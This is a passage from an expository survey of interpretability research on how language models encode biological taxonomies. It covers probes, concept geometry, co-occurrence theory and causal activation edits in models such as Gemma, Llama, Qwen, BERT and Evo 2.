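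The cosine between a parent's vector and the vector added to it to get its child's was also close to 0, as predicted, meaning the two were nearly at right angles. The results for Llama 3 8B were similar. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06.

These tests cover few kinds of organism. Only 15 of the noun concepts shown for Gemma are "animal" or its subgroups, and some of those, such as "young" and "domestic animal", are not taxonomic groups. Park and colleagues plotted mammals, birds, fish and other familiar groups using word lists that they generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand. Sakata and colleagues point out that the method also works only for concepts that are single tokens, which excludes most species names.

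### The objection from high dimension

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these patterns are trivial. They found the same right angles and polytopes for categories of random words, and right angles even between opposites. They say this happens because whitening a high-dimensional space makes almost everything in it nearly perpendicular.

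A small example shows why this produces a false hierarchy. Suppose the vectors for "oak", "fox", "spoon" and "Tuesday" have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Call all four words the parent category and "oak" and "fox" the child, and represent each category by the average of its words:

$$p = \left(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14\right), \qquad c = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0, 0\right), \qquad (c - p) \cdot p = \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{16} - \tfrac1{16} - \tfrac1{16} = 0 .$$

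The difference between the child category's vector and the parent's is exactly perpendicular to the parent's vector, even though the categories are nonsense. This happens whenever the parent's word list includes the child's words.

Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. The argument still holds approximately, because the cosine of two random directions in 2,048 dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02.

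The polytopes are even weaker evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four random points in 2,048 dimensions will practically never lie in one plane.

#### What the shuffled baselines rule out

In an online reply to critics, Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. A revised version of the paper added several. The table compares the results of these baselines with the cosine expected if all token vectors were unrelated and each category's vector were the simple average of its words' vectors.

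| Comparison | Cosine found in Gemma | Expected for unrelated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| True parent, all words | Near 0 | 0 |
| Random concept as the parent | Far from 0 | About −0.7 |
| Shuffled vectors, all words | Near 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70 per cent samples | Around −0.2 | About −0.2 |
| True parent, separate 70 per cent samples | Near 0 | About −0.2 |

Park and colleagues present the random-parent result as evidence that the right angles aren't just a by-product of high dimension, but it seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest. If *w* and *p* are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between *w* − *p* and *p* is −0.71, because *p* appears in both with opposite signs. So the unrelated vectors in the objection would fail this test too.

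Only the last row contradicts the objection. When the researchers draw separate samples of words for parent and child, the parent's sample no longer contains all the child's words. For unrelated vectors, this breaks the cancellation in the oak and fox example, and the expected cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child. The cosine for Gemma's real vectors stays near 0, which is possible because different samples of animal words have similar averages. That similarity can't come from whitening alone, because the shuffled vectors went through the same whitening.

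Similarity between sibling categories is better evidence of a taxonomy than similarity between parents and children. Park and colleagues found that concepts closer together in WordNet generally had vectors with higher cosine similarity, and this held for siblings such as "bird" and "mammal". After shuffling, parents and children still resembled each other because they shared words, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. Siblings such as these share almost no words, so their similarity in the real model must come from the vectors themselves.

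Golechha and colleagues are therefore correct that right angles and polytopes don't establish a taxonomy. Even with real categories, averaging guarantees part of the pattern. The animal vector is roughly the average of its subgroups' vectors, so if mammals lie further along it than the average animal, other groups must lie less far, and the subgroups' additions to it must average roughly zero. But their broader suggestion that random data give similar results doesn't apply to the results for held-out words or siblings.

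The critics' example of opposites is also doubtful. They had plotted words for sadness and joy, and Park replied that the plot contained no estimated vector for joy. When Park estimated both vectors, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the typical size for random directions. A shared component for "emotion" could explain this.

The right angles also depend on whitening. Park and colleagues found cosines clearly different from 0 when they centred the original vectors but did not whiten them. They know how to choose the transformation only for the final layer, and describe the geometry of earlier layers as an open question. A researcher who trains probes for "animal" and "bird" on layer 8 activations therefore has no reason to expect a right angle between the raw probe directions.

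### A taxonomy from word co-occurrence

Siblings could be similar simply because of which words appear near each other in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) worked out what arrangement these word patterns would produce.

For two words *i* and *j*, let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding them near each other and $P_i P_j$ the probability if their positions were independent. Nava and Wyart measure co-occurrence by

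$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

which is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts and can't exceed 2. They counted pairs of words up to 16 positions apart in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. On average, *M* fell steadily with the number of links between the words in WordNet's noun hierarchy. It also fell with distance among pairs whose lowest shared ancestor was at the same depth, so the pattern isn't just an effect of specific groups co-occurring more than general ones.

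A simple curve fits the averages:

$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

| Links, *d* | Example | *f*(*d*) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bird and bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | Bird and animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | Bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | Bird and plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | Bird and flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

These values describe typical pairs at each distance, not the example words themselves.

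#### The seven-word tree

In an example hierarchy, "organism" has two children, "plant" and "animal". "Plant" has the children "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has "bird" and "fish". A 7 × 7 table of *f*(*d*) for each pair gives the co-occurrence that the curve predicts.

An eigenvector of this table is a list of seven numbers, one per word. Multiplying the list by the table scales every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, in effect builds them from the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its number in the normalised eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

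The pattern for birds against fish is 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the other five words. Multiplying the row for "bird" by this pattern gives

$$f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166 = 1.80 .$$

The row for "fish" gives −1.80. Every other word is equally far from "bird" and "fish", so the two contributions to its row cancel and its value stays at 0. The pattern has grown by a factor of 1.80, which is its eigenvalue. The pattern that contrasts flowers with trees has the same eigenvalue by symmetry.

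For plants against animals, the pattern is 1 for "plant", 0.867 for "flower" and "tree", and the same numbers with a minus sign for "animal", "bird" and "fish". The row for "plant" then gives

$$f(0) - f(2) + 2 \times 0.867 \times \big(f(1) - f(3)\big) = 1.801 + 1.734 \times 0.524 = 2.71 .$$

The first part is the same as for birds and fish. The rest comes from the words for flowers and trees, which co-occur more with "plant" than with "animal". The broader distinction has the larger eigenvalue because more words contribute to it.

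| Pattern | Organism | Plant | Flower, tree | Animal | Bird, fish | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all | 1.03 | 1 | 0.60, 0.60 | 1 | 0.60, 0.60 | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 0 | 1 | 0.87, 0.87 | −1 | −0.87, −0.87 | 2.71 |
| Flowers against trees | 0 | 0 | 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1.80 |
| Birds against fish | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, −1 | 1.80 |

The other three patterns, with eigenvalues of 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, contrast general words such as "plant" with specific ones such as "flower". The plant–animal pattern accounts for 20 per cent of the total, and each finer split accounts for 13 per cent.

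Nava and Wyart prove that this order doesn't depend on the exact curve. For any tree that splits in two at each branching point and has branches of equal length, a positive and strictly decreasing *f* gives a leading pattern with the same sign for all words. Among the patterns that separate branches, the leading one for a broad split is at least as strong as the leading one for a finer split. They extend the result to regular trees with more than two branches at each point. The order resembles the one in Saxe's theory of learning, but it comes from which words appear together rather than from a list of properties such as "has roots".

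The two finer splits have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of them is an equally valid pattern. In real data, small irregularities determine the mixture. The third component from a principal component analysis of organism names is therefore unlikely to be exactly "birds against fish", even if the model follows the theory perfectly. The components also depend on which names are included. If most of them are birds, differences among birds can outweigh the difference between kingdoms.

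#### Tests in word2vec and Gemma 2B

In the organism example, Nava and Wyart found the patterns in the predicted order both in word2vec-style vectors they built from the Wikipedia counts and in Gemma 2B's whitened unembedding vectors. The first pattern had the same sign throughout, the second separated plants from animals, and later ones made finer distinctions. They chose this tree as an illustration, favouring common words, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

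For a systematic test, they reduced WordNet to 11,735 concepts, each with a word of its own that is a single token for Gemma. From these they sampled trees of 15 words in which every word above the bottom level has two children, up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 top words. They then compared the leading *k* patterns from the theory with the leading *k* patterns from the vectors, using

$$g(k) = \frac1k \lVert U_k^{\top} V_k \rVert_F^2 .$$

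The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the two sets of patterns, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space, and *k*/15 on average if one of them is random. Comparing whole sets avoids the problem of tied patterns.

The vectors from both word2vec and Gemma fit the theory much better than they did when shuffled across the vocabulary. They also fit better than in a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 top words qualified, and for most of them the fit was still better than in the stricter control.

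Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' angle test on artificial vectors generated from *f*(*d*) alone. The cosines between a parent's vector and what each child adds to it were again close to 0, though not exactly 0 even without noise. No language model produced these vectors, so finding the same angles in Gemma isn't evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

#### The step from unembedding vectors to hidden activations

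The main limitation for probing is that these tests used Gemma's unembedding vectors, whereas a probe reads hidden activations.

Nava and Wyart ran one check on hidden activations. They gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B one capitalised name at a time, such as "Cat" or "Sea Turtle", and took the middle-layer activation at the last token. The arrangement of these activations matched the theory better than the shuffled controls did, but much less closely than the unembedding vectors did.

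The weaker match doesn't show that hidden activations encode less taxonomy. The researchers tried only one layer and one kind of prompt per model, and names without context often gave poor results in the studies of layer curves. They also only centred these activations, so the leading patterns reflect whatever makes them vary most, such as spelling or position. A logistic probe can also use a direction along which the activations vary little.

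The theory also assumes regular trees and words with a single meaning. The real tree of life is irregular, with far more insects than conifers, and many organism names are ambiguous. Nava and Wyart leave ambiguous words to future work and don't model how a transformer learns.

### Does an origin in word statistics make the taxonomy less real?

Nava and Wyart conclude that this geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence supports the claim that function does not drive the geometry in word2vec, where they can derive the arrangement from the counts. For Gemma, they show that word statistics are sufficient to explain the pattern, but other causes could have contributed.

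A language model learns about oaks and foxes almost entirely from text, so any taxonomy it has must come from patterns in text. These patterns also reflect the world to some extent, since people write about birds and fish together partly because both are animals. If a model places most organisms nearer to their relatives than to other organisms, that arrangement is real, whatever produced it, and a later layer could use it just as well as if training had shaped it for that purpose.

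The origin of the arrangement matters more for predicting where it will fail. Texts about koalas often mention eucalyptus, and texts about bees often mention flowers. If co-occurrence alone determined the arrangement, such pairs would lie closer together than their taxonomy implies. A model that had learned something more general about kingdoms could still represent koalas far from eucalyptus.

One could test this by measuring the similarity of activations for many pairs of organisms and predicting it from their co-occurrence and taxonomic distance. If adding taxonomic distance to co-occurrence improves the prediction for new organisms, direct co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation. The remainder could still come from subtler statistics, such as koalas and wombats both appearing near "marsupial", so the test can't fully separate knowledge of taxonomy from word statistics.

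### Recovering distances instead of classes

A probe can also predict how far apart two organisms are in a taxonomy, instead of which group each belongs to. The researcher trains a matrix *B* so that, for every pair of organisms,

$$\lVert B\,(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between them. The squared length works well for trees because of the right angles in Park and colleagues' theory. If each link in the tree adds a step of length 1 at right angles to all other steps, "bird" and "fish" are two steps apart and have a squared distance of exactly 2. "Bird" and "flower" are four steps apart and have a squared distance of 4.

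Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), cited by Nava and Wyart, found that a linear transformation of language models' activations can recover distances in WordNet's hypernym graph. This is closer to a test of taxonomy than a high classifier score is, because the transformation has to fit the distances between groups as well as their boundaries.

Distance probes can overfit badly. A list of 500 organisms gives 124,750 pairs but only 500 activations. If each activation has 4,096 numbers and the points are in general position, some matrix can move them into any arrangement, including a tree with the organisms' names shuffled. Testing on new pairs of the same organisms wouldn't reveal this, so researchers have to test on organisms left out of training, preferably whole branches of the taxonomy.

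#### Bacteria in the DNA model Evo 2

The interpretability company Goodfire used such a test on Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute trained to predict DNA sequences instead of words. Goodfire's study, *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, covers more than 2,400 species of bacteria and no plants or animals, although Evo 2's training data include all domains of life.

The researchers sampled random 4,000-letter stretches of DNA that together covered about 5 per cent of each species' genome. They averaged the activations at layer 24 of 32 over the second half of each stretch. Comparing the same gene in every species would have been misleading, because similar inputs produce similar activations whatever the model has learned. Random sampling helps to avoid this problem, much as the spelling controls do for organism names.

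The researchers then trained a linear map to ten dimensions so that the angle between two species matched their evolutionary distance, taken from a published tree based on differences in 120 genes. The correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.98, and the ten dimensions accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the averaged activations.

When Goodfire held out whole branches of the tree, the correlation fell to about 0.9. On a test set that wasn't made of whole branches, the map did about as well as on its training data, so an ordinary split would not have shown the drop. Goodfire suggests that each branch may have its own direction, which the map can't learn to ignore if the branch is missing from training.

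Evo 2's arrangement may also come from simple statistics. The researchers could predict the species' positions in the ten dimensions from the frequencies of DNA sequences up to four letters long, with a correlation of about 0.9. Closely related bacteria tend to have similar frequencies, much as related organisms tend to appear in similar texts.

Models trained on DNA learn patterns that tend to follow descent, because genomes are a direct product of evolution. Language models learn from text, which reflects how people talk about organisms. This agrees with descent for oaks and beeches but less well for crocodiles. For a language model, one could train one distance probe on WordNet links and another on evolutionary distances, then compare the probes on held-out animals for which the two measures disagree.

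## Whether the model uses the information a probe finds

A probe and the later layers of a model take the same activation as input, but they can depend on different parts of it. A probe may therefore separate birds from fish perfectly using parts that have no effect on the model's next word. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activation during a run and compare the model's outputs with and without the change.

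### How an accurate probe can find unused information

Suppose two numbers in the activation for an organism's name are both 1 for birds and −1 for fish. Suppose also that when the text continues "is covered in", the later layers use only the second number to predict "feathers" or "scales". A probe trained on the first number would be 100 per cent accurate, but setting that number to 0 for every organism would not change the model's predictions.

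A probe could easily find information that is left over from earlier processing and no longer affects the model's output. The model may also use the information for some outputs and not for others. For example, the fact that a sparrow is a bird and not a fish helps in predicting what covers its body, but not the first letter of its name. A test can therefore only show whether the model uses the information for the outputs tested.

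### Comparing probe scores with behaviour

If models use the information that probes find, one might expect models with higher probe scores to perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this for syntax in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025). They trained probes to recover which word depends on which in a sentence. They also used 67,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, to measure how often each model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

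The main probe's score explained about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant, and the other two probes did no better. The correlation was significant for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to. That may be a coincidence, because a control probe for distances between static word vectors also correlated strongly with one of the grammar tests. For some of the hardest sentences, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the one link that mattered, such as the link from subject to verb. Its success matched the model's in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases.

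This is evidence against using probe scores to predict behaviour, at least for grammar. But a particular model could use its syntactic information and still fail for other reasons, so researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses that information.

### Removing a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting a property from the activations. If the model needs the property, its predictions should get worse. For a logistic probe with weight vector *w*, the deletion is

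$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

In the two-dimensional example, the probe has *w* = (2, −1), the oak is at (1.0, 0.5) and the wolf is at (−0.8, 1.1). Deleting the probe's direction moves the oak to (0.4, 0.8) and the wolf to (0.28, 0.56). For both, *w* · *h*′ is now 0, so the probe gives them the same probability. But they are still at different points, and a new probe could separate them. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe after each deletion and deleted its directions too, until no linear probe did more than one percentage point better than the majority baseline.

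They applied this method to BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion (%) | Words correct after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
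| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT's activations damaged its word predictions far more than deleting random directions did, so the predictions depended on that information. Deleting information about where phrases start did no damage, although a probe could detect phrase starts well. The last row is hard to interpret because the deletion removed almost everything from BERT's activations, which have only 768 numbers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage.

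These figures come from runs in which the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, slightly more than random deletion did. So BERT may have made a little use of phrase boundaries when the task was harder.

Whether a word starts a phrase is a two-class distinction, like plant versus animal, yet removing it took 18 rounds of training a probe and deleting its direction. Deleting the single direction of a plant–animal probe would therefore probably leave the distinction decodable. Repeated deletion also needs many examples. Elazar and colleagues trained their probes on 100,000 words. With a few hundred organisms, each new probe would partly fit chance patterns, and deleting its direction would remove unrelated information.

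### Turning a sparrow into a fish

Deleting the information a probe finds tests only whether the model's predictions get worse. Moving an activation from one category to another is a more specific test, because the researcher can say in advance what the new output should be.

In the nested arrangement, birds are at (2, 1, 0) and fish are at (2, −1, 0), where the first number separates animals from plants. If the activation at "sparrow" is (2.1, 0.9, 0.1), adding the fish position minus the bird position, (0, −2, 0), moves it to (2.1, −1.1, 0.1). The activation is now near the fish position and still on the animal side.

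Another method copies part of an activation from a run on a real fish. If *a* is a direction of length 1 that separates birds from fish, the new activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{sparrow}} + \big((h_{\text{trout}} - h_{\text{sparrow}}) \cdot a\big)\, a .$$

With a trout at (1.9, −1.2, −0.2) and *a* = (0, 1, 0), the sparrow moves to (2.1, −1.2, 0.1). It takes on the trout's position along *a* and keeps its own position in every other direction.

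After either edit, the model continues its run from the changed activation. If the model uses the category, the edit should change some answers but not others.

| Text | Usual continuation | Continuation after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "The sparrow is a kind of" | "bird" | "fish" |
| "The sparrow has a body covered in" | "feathers" | "scales" |
| "The sparrow breathes with its" | "lungs" | "gills" |
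| "The sparrow is not a plant but an" | "animal" | "animal" |
| "The word sparrow begins with the letter" | "s" | "s" |

The second and third rows are better evidence than the first, because an edit along a direction could raise the probability of the word "fish" without changing anything else the model predicts about the animal. If the edit also makes the model predict that the sparrow has scales and gills, later layers have used the edited information to predict the sparrow's traits.

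The last two rows check whether the edit is too broad or too strong. The fourth row should stay the same if the bird-to-fish direction is at right angles to the plant-to-animal one, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts. If the last row changes, the edit has damaged information about the word itself. One should also test the edit on other birds and in the opposite direction, from fish to bird.

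### Organisms in four language models

Sakata and colleagues applied this type of edit to organisms, as well as to places, people, organisations and research topics. They took their organisms from Park and colleagues' data and arranged them by rank. For example, the parent of "panther" is Carnivora, whose parent is "mammal". They built their method on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others.

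#### From a child to its parent

Their method starts from the model's own computation. In Llama 3.1 8B it works as follows:

1. Save the activation *s* at the last token of a child, such as "panther", at layer 12. In the same prompt, save the average activation *o* over the tokens of its parent, "Carnivora", at layer 21.
2. Approximate the way *o* depends on *s* by a linear map, *o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*. The matrix *W* is the average, over eight training pairs, of the derivatives of *o* with respect to *s*.
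3. Run the map backwards with an approximate inverse, *W*†, that keeps only the 160 strongest directions. This gives *v* = *W*†(*o* − *b*), a direction in the space of child activations.
4. Average *v* over children with the same parent and scale the result to length 1.

The method assigns a new organism to the parent whose vector has the largest dot product with the organism's activation. The linear baseline, a support vector machine (SVM), finds the directions that best separate labelled children. The map *W* describes how changes in the child's activation affect the parent's, so the method seems more likely than the SVM to find directions that later layers respond to.

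The vectors for held-out groups still come from correctly labelled pairs, so the test shows that the map works on new branches, but not that the method can discover a group without labels.

To change an organism's parent, the researchers edited the activation at the last token of its name in every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\, \lVert h \rVert\, (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}) .$$

The edit uses a separately chosen β for each model, between 0.085 and 0.125. If the two parent vectors are at right angles, their difference has length 1.41, so an edit with β = 0.085 moves the activation by 12 per cent of its length at each layer. An edit succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one.

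#### Accuracy and success

These are the results for organisms:

| Model | Accuracy | Edits that succeed | SVM accuracy | SVM edits that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The results cover only organisms whose group the models could already identify. The first two columns use organisms that all four models classified correctly in a multiple-choice question, while the SVM columns use the organisms that each model classified correctly. Using each model's own list instead of the shared one changes the scores of Sakata and colleagues' method by at most six points.

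Probe accuracy is a poor guide to whether edits succeed here. Accuracy is slightly higher in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but edits succeed less than a quarter as often in Qwen3 14B. Counting each edit as either a success or a failure also hides partial effects. If an edit changes the probability of "bird" from 0.60 to 0.20 and that of "fish" from 0.01 to 0.10, the odds of "fish" against "bird" rise thirtyfold, but the edit still counts as a failure.

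Conversely, Llama 3.1 8B could produce the correct group even when the linear method assigned the wrong one from its activations. The method placed the dolphin among the fish, although the model had already picked the right answer for this item, as the filter required.

#### Controls

Sakata and colleagues ran one control for accuracy and one for the edits, and averaged the results over all five domains. When they shuffled the parents among the test items, accuracy fell from between 0.74 and 0.84 to below 0.02. This rules out that the method only tells specific terms from general ones. The control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's because the researchers didn't fit the method to the shuffled labels. Accuracy had to fall, since a method that is right 75 per cent of the time can match wrong labels at most 25 per cent of the time. The results on held-out branches are better evidence against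 memorising.

As a control for the edits, they replaced each difference between parent vectors with a random direction of the same length. In Llama 3.1 8B, success fell from 0.56 to 0.0014, so an edit of that size doesn't usually change the answer by itself. But this is a weak control, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses.

A further check applied each edit to items from a third group, for which the answer should not change. Llama 3.1 8B lost 21 per cent of its correct answers on these items. With the SVM's edits it lost 19 per cent, though those edits succeeded much less often on their intended targets.

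#### Effects on higher groups

If the model uses the groups as a hierarchy, changing an organism's order should also change its class when the new order belongs to a different class. Moving a panther from the carnivores to an order of birds should make it a bird, but moving it to the rodents should leave it a mammal. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then asked about each level separately.

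| Model | New order in the same class: order changes | New order in the same class: class stays | New order in another class: order changes | New order in another class: class changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Llama 3.1 8B comes closest to treating the groups as a hierarchy. Its answer for the class changes when it should and almost always stays the same otherwise. In Llama 3.2 3B, the original class remains the top answer in only 65 per cent of the cases where it should.

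The last row is the most surprising. When the new order belonged to another class, Qwen3 14B almost never preferred the new order to the old one, but it preferred the new class 80 per cent of the time. The edits therefore affected its predictions about these organisms. Perhaps they carried enough information to identify the class, such as birds, but not the order within it.

Each row comes from only 46 to 55 organisms. The prompts contained eight solved examples instead of five, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the main results. The researchers asked about each level separately, so the scores don't measure how often an organism's whole path changed consistently.

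### Membership or resemblance

Moving the sparrow's activation from "bird" to "fish" could succeed whether the activation encodes that the sparrow belongs to the category "bird" or only that it resembles typical birds. Category and resemblance usually agree, but penguins are birds that don't closely resemble typical ones, and bats are mammals that resemble birds in some ways.

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models questions about an invented property, such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" A model that follows category membership should answer yes for every bird and no for everything else. The experiment covered 44 broad categories, including some that are not organisms, such as vehicles and toys.

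The models' answers matched category membership 79 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models were also more likely to answer yes when the two things were similar, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 for a similarity measure based on human judgements and 0.26 to 0.42 for one based on how words occur in text. On the human measure, a bee is closer to "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

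Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activation that encodes "B is a kind of A". Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a set of directions so that copying the activation's position along them from one run to another changes the answer as intended. For example, they copied from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids, which should change the answer from "no" to "yes". This worked best around the last token of the second noun, in the early to middle layers.

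When similarity was based on human judgements, the copied information produced the intended answer 80 to 85 per cent of the time on a balanced set of questions. On a harder set, which had only untypical members and similar non-members, it did so 63 to 67 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that membership and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models.

However, the size of the drop depends on how similarity is measured. The score fell by only three to five points when the measure was based on text. Part of the larger drop may also come from mistakes the models make without any edit, because the score assumes that the correct answer is always the one that follows membership. The experiment still gives good evidence that the models use something close to category membership. But a probe for "bird" may detect a mixture of membership and resemblance, and the model may use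 the same mixture.

### A hierarchy of features for 26 animals

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* uses sparse autoencoder features to study hierarchy. Its method groups features from neighbouring layers that activate on the same tokens, sets each group to zero, and keeps the groups whose removal changes the model's answer most.

The tree of 26 animals, which was very accurate for classes and less so for orders and families, came from this method. An animal's features for class, order and family were generally nested. To build the tree, the researchers compared the family sets of every two animals, *A* and *B*, by their overlap:

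$$J(A, B) = \frac{\text{number of features in both sets}}{\text{number of features in either set}} .$$

If two animals have 40 features each and share 30, the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6.

The researchers chose features by the effect of removing them, so this result is more closely tied to the model's answers than a probe score is. Removal shows that the features matter for an animal's answer, but not that the shared ones represent "mammal" or "bird". Edits meant to move an animal from one group to another would test that, but they worked poorly. This failure is hard to interpret because Gemma 2 2B made mistakes on the questions even without edits. On facts about countries, which the model answered perfectly, the same method changed one country to another 96 per cent of the time.

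### Circuits for animacy

A plant–animal probe may be detecting animacy, which models use to predict words. Punzo and colleagues looked for the components responsible for this use in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. They compared sentence beginnings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", where the next noun should be a person, with "The bridge was flooded by the", where it should be an inanimate cause. For each beginning, they subtracted the average score of about 450 inanimate nouns from that of about 450 animate ones.

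They then searched for a circuit, a set of connections between components that accounts for the difference. To test a set, they ran the model on the "flooded" sentence but replaced the signals on those connections with the ones from the "inspected" sentence. If the score moved to its value for "inspected", the set explained the whole difference. In Qwen3 4B, 1.7 per cent of the connections were enough to recover at least 85 per cent of the difference. The other models needed 7 to 13 per cent of their connections.

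The effect depended mostly on a much smaller core of connections. Disabling the 20 highest-ranked connections removed over 90 per cent of the effect in every model, while disabling other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. The circuits transferred poorly to a test with new sentences and new nouns to predict, choosing correctly in only 5 to 52 per cent of cases, compared with 84 to 94 per cent for the full models.

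All the animate nouns referred to people, and the verb determined which kind of noun should follow. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the difference between plants and animals, but it matters for interpreting edits to organism names. If moving the model's representation of "oak" towards those of animals makes "laughed" a more likely next word, the edit may have changed how the model represents the oak's animacy rather than its kingdom. A better test uses outputs that depend on kingdom and not on animacy, such as whether the organism's cells have cellulose walls.

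The circuits come only from the 45 to 50 per cent of sentence pairs that the models handled correctly. Sakata and colleagues' results also come only from cases that the models handled correctly.

### What a failed edit can mean

When an edit doesn't change the model's output as expected, the model may not use the information. Or the researcher may have picked a poor direction, edited the wrong place, or changed only one of several copies of the information.

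#### A poor direction

A direction can be good for classifying and bad for changing the output. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared ways to find a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. Each method used 400 training examples, and the edit copied the activation's position along one direction, as in the trout example. For Pythia 6.9B, these are the average changes in the log odds of the intended word:

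| How the researchers found the direction | Change in log odds |
|---|---|
| Trained to change the output | 9.95 |
| Logistic probe | 3.42 |
| Difference between class means | 2.91 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.01 |

A change of 3.42 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about 31, and a change of 9.95 by about 21,000. If the researchers had tested only the Fisher discriminant, they might have concluded that the model hardly used the information. The Fisher discriminant's poor result is expected because 400 examples are far too few to estimate how 4,096 numbers vary together.

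Training a direction can force the model to produce arbitrary outputs, so a successful edit is convincing only if the same procedure fails on an arbitrary task. Arora and colleagues measured this effect by training directions to produce unrelated words. After they adjusted for it, logistic probes did better than trained directions in every model with 160 million parameters or more.

Sakata and colleagues' results for organisms also support the poor-direction explanation. When they used one map for all five domains instead of separate maps, accuracy for organisms in Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, but the success of edits fell from 0.57 to 0.25. The model and the activations were the same, so the difference must come from the directions.

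Success also depended on the prompt. With plain lines of the form "X is a Y", success for organisms rose from 0.57 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.41 to 0.63 in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 14B, success for edits based on class means rose from 0.15 to 0.54. The figure of 0.12 for that model therefore comes from one method and one prompt and is weak evidence that the model ignores taxonomic groups.

#### The wrong layer

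A probe can still decode information at an organism's name after the model has finished using it there. When Sakata and colleagues restricted their edits in Llama 3.1 8B to layers 1 to 10, the edits succeeded 40 per cent of the time on average across the five domains, compared with 4 per cent for layers 12 to 21 and 0.2 per cent for layers 21 to 30.

Changing the information at the name token in layer 12 had little effect, even though a probe could read the parent groups from that layer with an accuracy of 0.75. Attention had probably already carried the information to later tokens. If so, a peak in probe accuracy at layer 12 would show the best layer for reading the category, but that layer would be a poor place to change it.

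#### Several copies

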